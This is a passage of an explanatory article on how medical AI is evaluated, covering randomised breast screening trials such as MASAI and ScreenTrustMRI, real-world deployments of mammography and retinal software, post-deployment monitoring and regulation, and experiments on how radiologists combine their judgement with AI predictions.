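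The trial therefore gives good evidence that this kind of screening can save a great deal of work without a large increase in missed cancers, but it does not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. Lund University nevertheless announced the results under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases". In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called the 12% reduction "a clinically relevant improvement". A real reduction of that size would be clinically relevant, but a much larger trial would have to confirm it. A trial like MASAI would need about 570,000 women for a ratio of 0.88 to be just statistically significant, and about 1.2 million for an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of that size.

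The differences in interval cancer types are also uncertain. The largest difference was in the more aggressive subtypes, with 43 cases in the AI group and 59 in the standard group. Chance would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten, and Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons only as descriptive.

### Why the two groups had different numbers of cancers

The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant. Sensitivity here means the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the group screened without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from having fewer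 interval cancers.

Including interval cancers, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Randomisation should have given the two groups nearly the same number of tumours, so most of the extra 65 probably have counterparts in the standard group that were still undiagnosed after two years. Some of those will be found at the next screening, when they may be larger and harder to treat, but others might never cause symptoms. Later diagnoses in the standard group would show how much of the difference came from AI finding cancers earlier and how much was overdiagnosis.

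There is some evidence both for and against overdiagnosis. At the safety check, AI-supported screening had found 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the standard group. Lång and colleagues noted that this could indicate overdiagnosis, especially if the cancers were low-grade. But in the final results, sensitivity was higher for invasive cancer and not for in situ cancer, and Lund University describes most of the extra cancers as small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. This is more encouraging, although some small invasive tumours are harmless too.

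### ScreenTrustCAD: reading the same mammograms

Researchers can also have AI and radiologists read the same women's mammograms, as Dembrower and colleagues did at another Swedish site in ScreenTrustCAD, published in 2023. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had cleared it. The team could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

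*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, a ratio of 1.04 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). This estimate is far more precise than MASAI's early comparison of 244 cancers with 203, which had an interval of 1.0 to 1.5. MASAI compared separate groups of women, one of which may have had more tumours by chance. ScreenTrustCAD tested both combinations on the same women, so only the cancers that one combination found and the other missed could affect the comparison.

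As with the re-checking of disagreements, cancers that every reader missed do not distort this ratio. But the design cannot show which combination leads to fewer interval cancers. If the AI flagged a tumour that both radiologists had missed, the woman was treated, so nobody could observe what would have happened under ordinary double reading. The extra 11 cancers might have become dangerous or remained harmless. The count for one radiologist plus AI is also partly hypothetical, because a second radiologist was reading every mammogram.

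### ScreenTrustMRI: acting on a disagreement

When radiologists clear a mammogram that a model flags, the woman rarely has a biopsy to show which was right. In MASAI, the radiologists settled such disagreements themselves. At the safety check, the AI had given 2,875 women its top score of 10, and radiologists had recalled 416 of them. If any of the other 2,459 had tumours that the AI had detected but radiologists could not see, they were not recalled for further tests.

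Results on archived mammograms had seemed more promising than those of the trial. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of Transpara gave its top score to 45% of mammograms taken before an interval cancer. In the trial, interval cancers fell by only about 12%, if they fell at all. The difference may arise because a high score can help prevent an interval cancer only if somebody finds the tumour, and many women with high scores have no tumour.

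ScreenTrustMRI used an AI tool, AISmartDensity, to select candidates for MRI, a better test than mammography, from women whose mammograms radiologists at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm had cleared. According to Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, the tool rated 4,555 of 59,810 women (7.6%) as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the trial and were randomly assigned either to be offered an MRI scan or to continue with ordinary screening only.

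Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* that 559 of the 663 women assigned to MRI had the scan. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 36 of them, or about one in 16, and most of the tumours were invasive. Another 35 women had a biopsy that showed no cancer. Radiologists had cleared all 36 women with cancer, so the scans settle part of the disagreement in the AI's favour.

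The final results, published on 30 November 2026, cover 27 months of follow-up. The trial counted failures of early detection, meaning interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast* (Hall, 2026) reports rates of 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 per 1,000 in the control group. These rates represent only about 3 and 17 women, respectively. The benefit is clear, but its size is uncertain because a rough calculation from those numbers puts the true reduction between 40% and 95%.

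The low rate in the MRI group also seems to depend on how the trial counted cancers. About a quarter of the cancers found by the extra scans measured at least 17 millimetres, and three had reached the lymph nodes. Including these cancers would probably have raised the MRI group's rate well above 4.8 per 1,000, so the trial appears to have counted any cancer found by the extra scan as found in time. This is reasonable if the tumours would otherwise have grown for another year or two, but it favours MRI.

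### Was the AI right, or was MRI just a better test?

MRI is more sensitive than mammography, so it would find some cancers that mammography missed in almost any large group of women. In this trial, the AI selected all the participants, who were then randomly assigned to be offered an MRI scan or not. The randomised comparison therefore shows that MRI helps women selected by the AI, but not how much of the benefit depends on that selection.

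Two other comparisons suggest that the AI's selection of women matters a great deal. Gudmundsson reports that women whom the AI rated low-risk had just under 3 failures of early detection per 1,000, about a ninth of the rate among high-risk women without MRI. The low-risk women were not part of the randomised trial, and volunteers may differ from other women, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The second comparison is with DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, which make tumours harder to see on a mammogram. DENSE found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans, and ScreenTrustMRI found 64. The trials screened different populations, so the fourfold difference is only a rough guide to how much better the AI is than breast density for choosing whom to scan.

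The AI may have flagged some women with cancer without detecting the tumours that radiologists had missed. AISmartDensity combines three models. One detects signs of cancer, another estimates a woman's chance of developing it within five years, and the third estimates how hard her mammogram is to read. In 16 of the 36 women with cancer, the score for risk or for difficulty was higher than the score for signs of cancer. Some of these women may have been flagged only because a clear mammogram was weak evidence that they did not have cancer. Flagging them was still useful, because the doctors could then order a test that did not depend on the mammogram.

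The most direct way to test a model when it disagrees with experts is to choose cases that the experts consider settled but the model flags, apply a better test to a random half, and follow everyone. This requires a better test and enough money to use it on many people who turn out to be healthy. About 15 of every 16 women scanned in ScreenTrustMRI had no cancer diagnosis when Salim and colleagues reported, although doctors had not yet resolved suspicious findings in 24 women.

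### England's trial of nearly 700,000 women

In November 2026 the National Health Service began recruiting for EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), which will be much larger than MASAI. The £10 million programme should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It started in Cambridge, the first of 30 planned sites, and covers women aged 50 to 71 (The New Statesman, *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection*, 2026). Women attending routine screening will take part unless they opt out (Faisal, *NHS Launches the World's Largest AI Breast Screening Trial*, 2026).

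Two specialists now read every mammogram in the British programme, and the trial will test whether AI can safely do the work of one of them. At least one radiologist will still read each mammogram, 张 (2026) reports for the news agency Xinhua in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. The health service will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as current practice.

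MASAI found fewer interval cancers with AI, but a trial of EDITH's size could measure the difference much more precisely. British women also wait three years between screenings, compared with two years or less in Sweden, so interval cancers have longer to appear. If EDITH counts these cancers in two randomised groups of similar size, it would have a reasonable chance of showing whether a reduction like MASAI's is real.

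In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### A trial tests a way of working

MASAI tested one version of Transpara in combination with a rule for assigning readers, instructions about whom to recall, and a group of mostly experienced Swedish radiologists using one make of mammography machine. A hospital that changed any of these might get a different result. For example, radiologists who came to trust low scores too much might read those mammograms less carefully than the trial's radiologists did. Lång and colleagues warn that this could happen gradually, after good trial results have made people confident in the software.

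The scores also influenced which cancers the trial found. At the safety check, 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group had a score of 10. This proportion may overstate how well the AI ranks mammograms, because two radiologists read the mammograms with that score and knew the AI had rated them as suspicious. Mammograms with lower scores had only one reader, who saw a reassuring score and may have missed some tumours. The comparison between the randomised groups is still fair, but it measures the whole screening procedure rather than the AI alone.

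Software also changes faster than trials can finish. MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021, and its main result, published in January 2026, was still for Transpara 1.7.0. Lång and colleagues planned to store the mammograms so that researchers could run newer versions on them and compare the results with the women's known outcomes. This would quickly show whether an update had made the software worse. It is less useful for showing improvement, because a tumour that only the new version can detect may have no diagnosis in the records. It also cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

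Trials in other fields need different endpoints. The IDx-DR trial of retinal screening was prospective, but it measured the software's accuracy and did not compare two ways of screening. To find out whether the software prevents vision loss, researchers would have to randomise patients or clinics, then count how many people with serious disease reach an ophthalmologist in time and how many lose vision.

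No trial has yet followed women for long enough to show whether AI in breast screening prevents deaths, and the effect would be hard to measure. British screening examines about 2.1 million women a year and prevents about 1,300 deaths, according to University of Cambridge figures reported by Xinhua. If AI increased that benefit by a tenth, it would prevent about 22 more deaths among 350,000 women, spread over many years.

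Overdiagnosis will also take years to measure, and the chance to measure it may not last. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening. If women from MASAI's standard group have AI-supported screening at their next appointments, it could find the same kinds of harmless tumours in them that it found earlier in the AI group. The two groups' totals would then even out, and researchers could mistake overdiagnosis for earlier diagnosis.

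## Records from systems in routine use

A trial has entry rules, specially trained staff and an end date. In routine use, staff run an AI system on every patient who attends, with whatever camera the clinic owns, and keep using it as the equipment and the patients change. Records from routine use can reveal failures that a trial would miss, such as photographs too poor for the software to grade. But they rarely contain a fair comparison group, and most patients never have the test that would show whether the software was right.

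### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

PRAIM covered 461,818 women who attended breast screening at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023, more than four times as many as MASAI. It involved 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the results. Some of its authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI software.

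Vara's software tagged 57% of the mammograms "normal". It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5% for a "safety net". A radiologist first read the safety-net mammograms without help. If the radiologist saw nothing wrong, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert.

Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each chose whether to report that mammogram in Vara's viewer or the clinic's usual one. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of the two used Vara's viewer. This choice caused a serious problem, because radiologists could see the "normal" tags in Vara's worklist before making it. Some read the mammograms tagged normal quickly in Vara's viewer, then switched to the usual one for the rest, for practical reasons such as a zoom function that Vara's viewer lacked at first. The control group therefore got more than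 its share of suspicious mammograms.

The team learned of this from the radiologists during the study and changed its analysis. For each mammogram, it estimated the chance that it would be read with AI support, given which radiologists read it and whether the software had tagged it normal. It then weighted each mammogram by its estimated chance of being in the other group. If a pair of radiologists used AI for 900 of 1,000 mammograms tagged normal, each of the 900 would get a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 100 a weight of 0.9, so both groups would count as 90 mammograms.

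| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Invasive cancers, adjusted | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| In situ cancers, adjusted | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and recalls were about the same. Both results depend heavily on the weighting. Without it, the gain in detection is about 8% and the AI group has 16% more recalls, presumably because the radiologists who used AI most also tended to recall more women. The weighting accounted for whether a mammogram had a "normal" tag, but not for how suspicious those without the tag were. The team also repeated the analysis with an imaginary intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. That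 is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so this test could have missed a bias of several points.

The alerts provide more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them after clearing a mammogram and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers, so the paper's description of them as cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected is too strong. Still, the agreement between the two figures makes a real gain in detection likely.

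It is much less clear that the gain helped patients. In situ cancers account for more than half of it, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. As in MASAI, interval cancers are a better measure, but the team left them for a follow-up two to three years after screening.

The "normal" tags also need monitoring, because they may make radiologists less careful. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms with this tag, or 13 per 100,000. Radiologists in the control group found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomised, so the difference may be due to chance.

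### Photographs that the software would not grade

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* tested its retinal screening algorithm on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national programme. All of them were gradable, but clinics cannot limit themselves to gradable photographs.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using Google's retinal software. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had designed it to reject poor photographs to keep its answers accurate, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist on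 another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said the clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

Accuracy scores that leave out rejected photographs also leave out the referrals those rejections cause. Suppose software clears 95% of healthy patients with gradable photographs, but rejects a fifth of all photographs and sends those patients to a specialist. It then clears only 76% of healthy patients. Lowering the quality threshold would reduce these referrals but risk more wrong answers.

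The system could still work well in the same country. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, where the software gave referral advice immediately. Regional retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Measured against an adjudicated standard, the software detected 91.4% of vision-threatening disease and the specialists detected 84.8%, with nearly the same specificity (95.4% and 95.5%).

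This is good evidence that in ordinary screening the software can match or beat the specialists who would otherwise do the work. About 31.5% of the patients needed a referral, for reasons that included ungradable photographs and poor eyesight as well as retinopathy. The study did not establish how many of them received treatment in time to save their sight. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most evidence on retinal AI still concerns diagnostic accuracy, not patient outcomes.

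### Commercial systems compared on the same patients

A hospital choosing between products needs to see them tested on the same patients. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven commercial retinal algorithms on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. All seven were in clinical use somewhere or had regulatory approval. Each had to flag patients who had any retinopathy, however mild, or whose images were unreadable.

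The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and their specificity from 60% to 84% when measured against the Veterans Affairs graders' original decisions. Since those decisions could be wrong, three eye doctors regraded a sample of 735 visits without seeing the original grades, and a retina specialist settled their differences. The original graders had a sensitivity of 82.2% and a specificity of 84.4% against this new standard. Two algorithms were more sensitive but less specific than the graders, and only one algorithm was statistically indistinguishable from them on both measures.

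The most worrying result was for proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous grade. The original graders caught every gradable case in the sample, but one algorithm caught only 74.4%, which corresponds to missing 11 of 43 cases. Lee and colleagues had agreed not to name the companies, so hospitals could not use the results to avoid that product.

Image quality also differed between the two cities. The graders found 16.2% of visits ungradable in Seattle and 2.5% in Atlanta, where staff routinely used eye drops to widen patients' pupils. A routine step in the clinic can therefore affect how often software fails.

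In a larger comparison that names the products, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight systems on images from about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. The proposed use was to select which images people should grade. The table shows each system's results for referable disease, with the programme's final human grade as the reference standard.

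| System | Referable disease flagged | False alarms among other gradable visits | Visits left for people to grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

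NEC's and EyeArt's systems caught almost the same share of disease, but NEC's would have left human graders with about 50% more visits to grade. All eight systems did much better on the most serious cases, each catching at least 95.8% of proliferative disease. First-line human graders also caught 95.8%, but this comparison favours them because their grades often became the reference standard.

Performance on severe disease varied little between ethnic groups, which mattered because only about a third of patients were White. Performance varied more with age. For example, MONA's sensitivity for referable disease was 90% in patients under 30 and 76% in those aged 75 or over.

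Human graders found 5,622 of the London visits ungradable because of poor images. The published percentages imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of these for human attention, but MONA flagged only about 36% and cleared the rest, the opposite of the problem in Thailand. MONA may have been able to read some images that people could not, but clearing these patients is a risk until a programme has examined their eyes to check.

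The companies' results may also be better than average for the industry. Only 8 of 25 invited companies took part in London and 5 of 23 in the American study, and a company that expected a poor result had good reason to decline.

### What the labels left out

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) draws on 11 months of observation in 2019 in the radiology department of a large US hospital. There, 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, were evaluating five AI tools to decide whether to adopt them. The tools' developers had reported high scores, including an AUC of 0.93 for one that read mammograms and an accuracy of 0.989 for one that estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. All five tools disappointed the managers in pilots on the hospital's own images.

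To find the reason, the managers began to examine how the experts had made the labels. In the developers' comparison for the mammogram tool, radiologists had looked only at the current images, to give them the same information as the software. In practice, a radiologist who ignored a patient's earlier images would commit malpractice. One manager said the set-up was "not even close to real practice". A tool could beat radiologists under these conditions without being better at their actual job.

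The managers also found that their own experts' labels were less reliable than they had assumed. When they viewed the brain-tumour tool's output on a screen, they saw that it included part of the scalp. They then looked at the outline that a senior neuroradiologist had drawn as the correct answer, and disagreed about that too. There are several standards for outlining a tumour, and they produce different results.

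Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the labels captured experts' answers ("know-what") but not the working practices that make those answers dependable ("know-how"), such as comparing old images and weighing the patient's history. Their account of what the scores omitted is convincing, but it does not fully explain why the pilots failed. The mammogram tool's developers had used biopsy results as labels, while the hospital mostly used one radiologist's opinion, so some of the tool's apparent mistakes in the pilot may have been the radiologist's.

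The hospital went ahead with three of the tools anyway. One sorted chest X-rays so that radiologists would see urgent cases sooner. Managers could tolerate its errors because a radiologist would still read every X-ray. They went ahead with the bone-age and brain-tumour tools because the existing methods were so inconsistent that even an imperfect tool might improve on them. They could not justify the risks of the two breast cancer tools because they had no affordable way to tell whether the tool or the radiologist was right.

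### Monitoring before the diagnosis is known

After adopting a system, a hospital has to notice if the system gets worse, usually long before it knows which patients were ill. The most direct method is to audit a random sample. In the London programme, senior graders re-examine every visit in which the first grader found retinopathy and 10% of those in which the first grader found none. The same rule could apply if software were the first grader.

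As with any re-checking of agreements, the sample of cleared patients has to be large. If the share of cleared patients with referable disease doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the expected number in a sample of 1,000 would rise only from five to ten, a difference that chance could easily produce. Auditors can learn more from the same effort by oversampling patients who scored just below the cut-off, where mistakes are likely to be common, and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. They still have to include some patients with very low scores to find the model's most confident mistakes.

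Hospitals can track the software's outputs without any labels. Vara set its cut-offs so that the software would tag an average of 60% of mammograms normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In PRAIM the actual figures were 56.7% and 1.5%, and the company monitored the predictions live. At a site that screens 1,000 women a week, the weekly share of normal tags would usually vary by chance by no more than about three percentage points either way, so a drop to 45% caused by a new machine would be obvious within days.

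Such a change may reflect a difference in the patients rather than in the software's accuracy. In PRAIM, for instance, radiologists recalled about 95 of every 1,000 women at their first screening and 26 of every 1,000 at later ones, so a drive to recruit new women would alter the figures at any site. Outputs can also stay steady while accuracy falls, because extra misses and extra false alarms can cancel out. It therefore helps to track the inputs as well, including the patients' ages, the make of camera and the share of images that nobody can grade.

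*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports two tests of Google's mammography software. The first used 115,973 archived mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The software had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, and slightly lower specificity. The team then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting the results affect anyone's care. The data had shifted enough that the original cut-off would not have performed as expected and needed recalibrating.

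Linking the software's results to cancer registries is the strongest check, because registries include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, but it is also the slowest. Vara released ten updates during PRAIM, three of which changed the AI models, so the version that read a woman's mammogram may no longer be in use by the time her interval cancer appears in a registry. A hospital therefore has to record which version produced each result and, as the MASAI team planned, keep the images for testing newer versions.

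Registries will be especially informative about the 1,156 PRAIM alerts that radiologists saw and rejected. If many of the women later develop cancer in the area the software marked, the model was probably right. If few do, either the radiologists were right to reject the alerts or the tumours were harmless.

### What regulators require

The rules for approving medical AI have focused on accuracy. MIT Technology Review reported in 2020 that neither FDA clearance nor the European CE mark explicitly required evidence that an AI system improves patients' outcomes. At the hospital Lebovitz and colleagues studied, US rules also required developers to freeze a model before submitting it and to seek approval again for any improvement.

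In 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time, provided it follows the plan. In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life, but largely lets them choose the methods.

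Both systems also require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. This works better for a faulty pacemaker than for screening software, because a missed cancer looks like any other clear result until the patient becomes ill. Even then, somebody has to go back to the old scan and check the software's output.

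## Experiments in which experts check a system stronger than themselves

Most medical AI that the FDA has cleared is meant to assist doctors, who still make the final decision. But if the system is more accurate than the doctor, the doctor's changes can make its answers worse.

Let a be the system's accuracy, c the share of its mistakes that the expert corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the expert spoils. Then:

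accuracy after review = a + (1 − a)c − as

If a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and an expert corrects half of its 10 mistakes but wrongly changes 5% of its 90 right answers, accuracy rises slightly, to 90.5%. If the expert still corrects half of the mistakes but wrongly changes 10% of the right answers, accuracy falls to 86%. Review raises accuracy only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where c is the share of mistakes the expert corrects, s is the share of right answers the expert wrongly changes, and a is the system's accuracy before review. The value of a/(1 − a) is 9 for a system that is right 90% of the time and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time.

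To correct a system's mistake, an expert needs information the system lacks, such as the patient's history, or a different interpretation of the same image. The expert also has to recognise when to overrule the system, because on a yes-or-no question a system more accurate than the expert will be right in most of their disagreements.

### Radiologists given a better model's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, first published in 2023, with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding from the X-ray alone, or from the X-ray plus the patient's history, a model's predictions, or both. In one version, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of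 the same patient. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists who saw the X-ray and the history.

The model's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the model's prediction with a radiologist's own reading reached 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information to add. Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the model's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%.

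The model's predictions improved radiologists' performance when the predicted probability of a finding was close to zero, and worsened it when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who would have been confident that a finding was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people combine evidence:

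final log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a finding is present to the probability that it is absent. For an ideal reader, b and d are both 1, and the evidence from the AI includes only what it adds to the reader's own information. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. On its own, this mistake would have reduced the benefit but done no harm, because a reader who underweights good evidence still adjusts their estimate in the right direction.

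The harm came from a second mistake. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. Taken alone, the AI's output would double the odds. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its output adds nothing and the estimate should stay at 25%. A radiologist who counts it as separate evidence would raise the odds to 2 to 3, or 40%.

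These radiologists had little practice with the model beyond 50 example cases, so longer experience might have improved their judgement. The results held under several other reference standards, but all relied on radiologists' opinions. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment on AI advice.

### Which radiologists benefited

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 140 of these radiologists on 15 kinds of finding. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the probability the specialists assigned, on a scale from 0 to 100. Radiologists' average error without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With AI, the change in their error ranged from a 1.4-point decrease to a 1.3-point increase.

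Some of that spread is measurement noise. After allowing for it, Yu and colleagues found that the half of radiologists who benefited most improved by an average of 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by 0.36. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, previous use of AI and accuracy without AI did not predict who would benefit.

That last result depends on using separate cases to measure initial skill and improvement. A radiologist who does badly on a set of cases partly through bad luck will tend to do better on a second reading, with or without AI. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases for both measurements, weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more, but the pattern disappeared with separate cases. A hospital that assumes AI will mainly help its weaker readers may be relying on this kind of statistical mistake.

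The size of the AI's error was a better predictor. Radiologists did worse when the AI's prediction was further from the reference standard, which suggests they could not reliably tell its good predictions from its bad ones.

### What happens when the system is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this tendency in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

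The last column below is a rough calculation of overall accuracy on those 40 mammograms. A reader who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
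| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The very experienced radiologists corrected nearly half of the wrong suggestions, but they also replaced so many right ones with wrong answers that they did little better than if they had accepted every suggestion. The other two groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

These figures may not apply to ordinary practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the AI was simulated. Few hospitals would keep using a system that was wrong on 30% of mammograms, and readers who had time to learn its error rate would presumably trust it less.

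In a 2026 experiment with a real commercial system, ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Taib, Partridge and colleagues report in *Automation bias in action* that the readers worked for the British screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. On cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On healthy women's mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

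The readers could apparently dismiss many false alarms, perhaps because the software showed a score with each mark and a low score reassured them. They did much worse when the software marked nothing, since they then had no specific spot to check. Both changes could also have occurred because readers had become less willing to recall women by the second session, so the software may not have caused the whole drop in sensitivity.

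Experience seems to help most against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI marks. Where the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers' ratings of "unremarkable" fell from 19 out of 30 without the marks to 7 with them. Very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings out of 30 both times.

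Asking doctors to give their own answer before seeing the AI's may do little to protect them from its mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it first. When they answered first, they still changed their answer to match the advice in 61 of 180. Adding a heatmap of the areas behind the AI's recommendation roughly halved both figures. A heatmap can expose a mistake if it highlights an irrelevant area, but it may be less useful if it highlights the right area and the AI's conclusion is still wrong.

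### Teams compared with the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments from medicine and other fields in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 |
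| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but when the AI was the stronger of the two, people usually made its results worse. In two tasks from the same research group, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people working with the AI 69%. When it was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people working with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

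Comparing teams with the better of two measured scores is slightly unfair to the teams, because the higher score may be partly due to luck. That seems unlikely to explain a loss as large as 0.54. The more important limitation is that a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so the results mostly concern that arrangement.

The same researchers have since studied generative AI, including large language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, published in October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) reported results from 420 papers, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.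 The researchers' checks of the agents' work were also small.

Results from radiology are mixed. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement when radiologists used AI. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a test of a language-model assistant, radiologists made the correct diagnosis in 181 of 240 readings without the assistant and 188 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But Technology Networks reports that 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms were more accurate with AI support. None of these comparisons shows whether the AI would have done better without the radiologists.

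### Whether experts lose their skill

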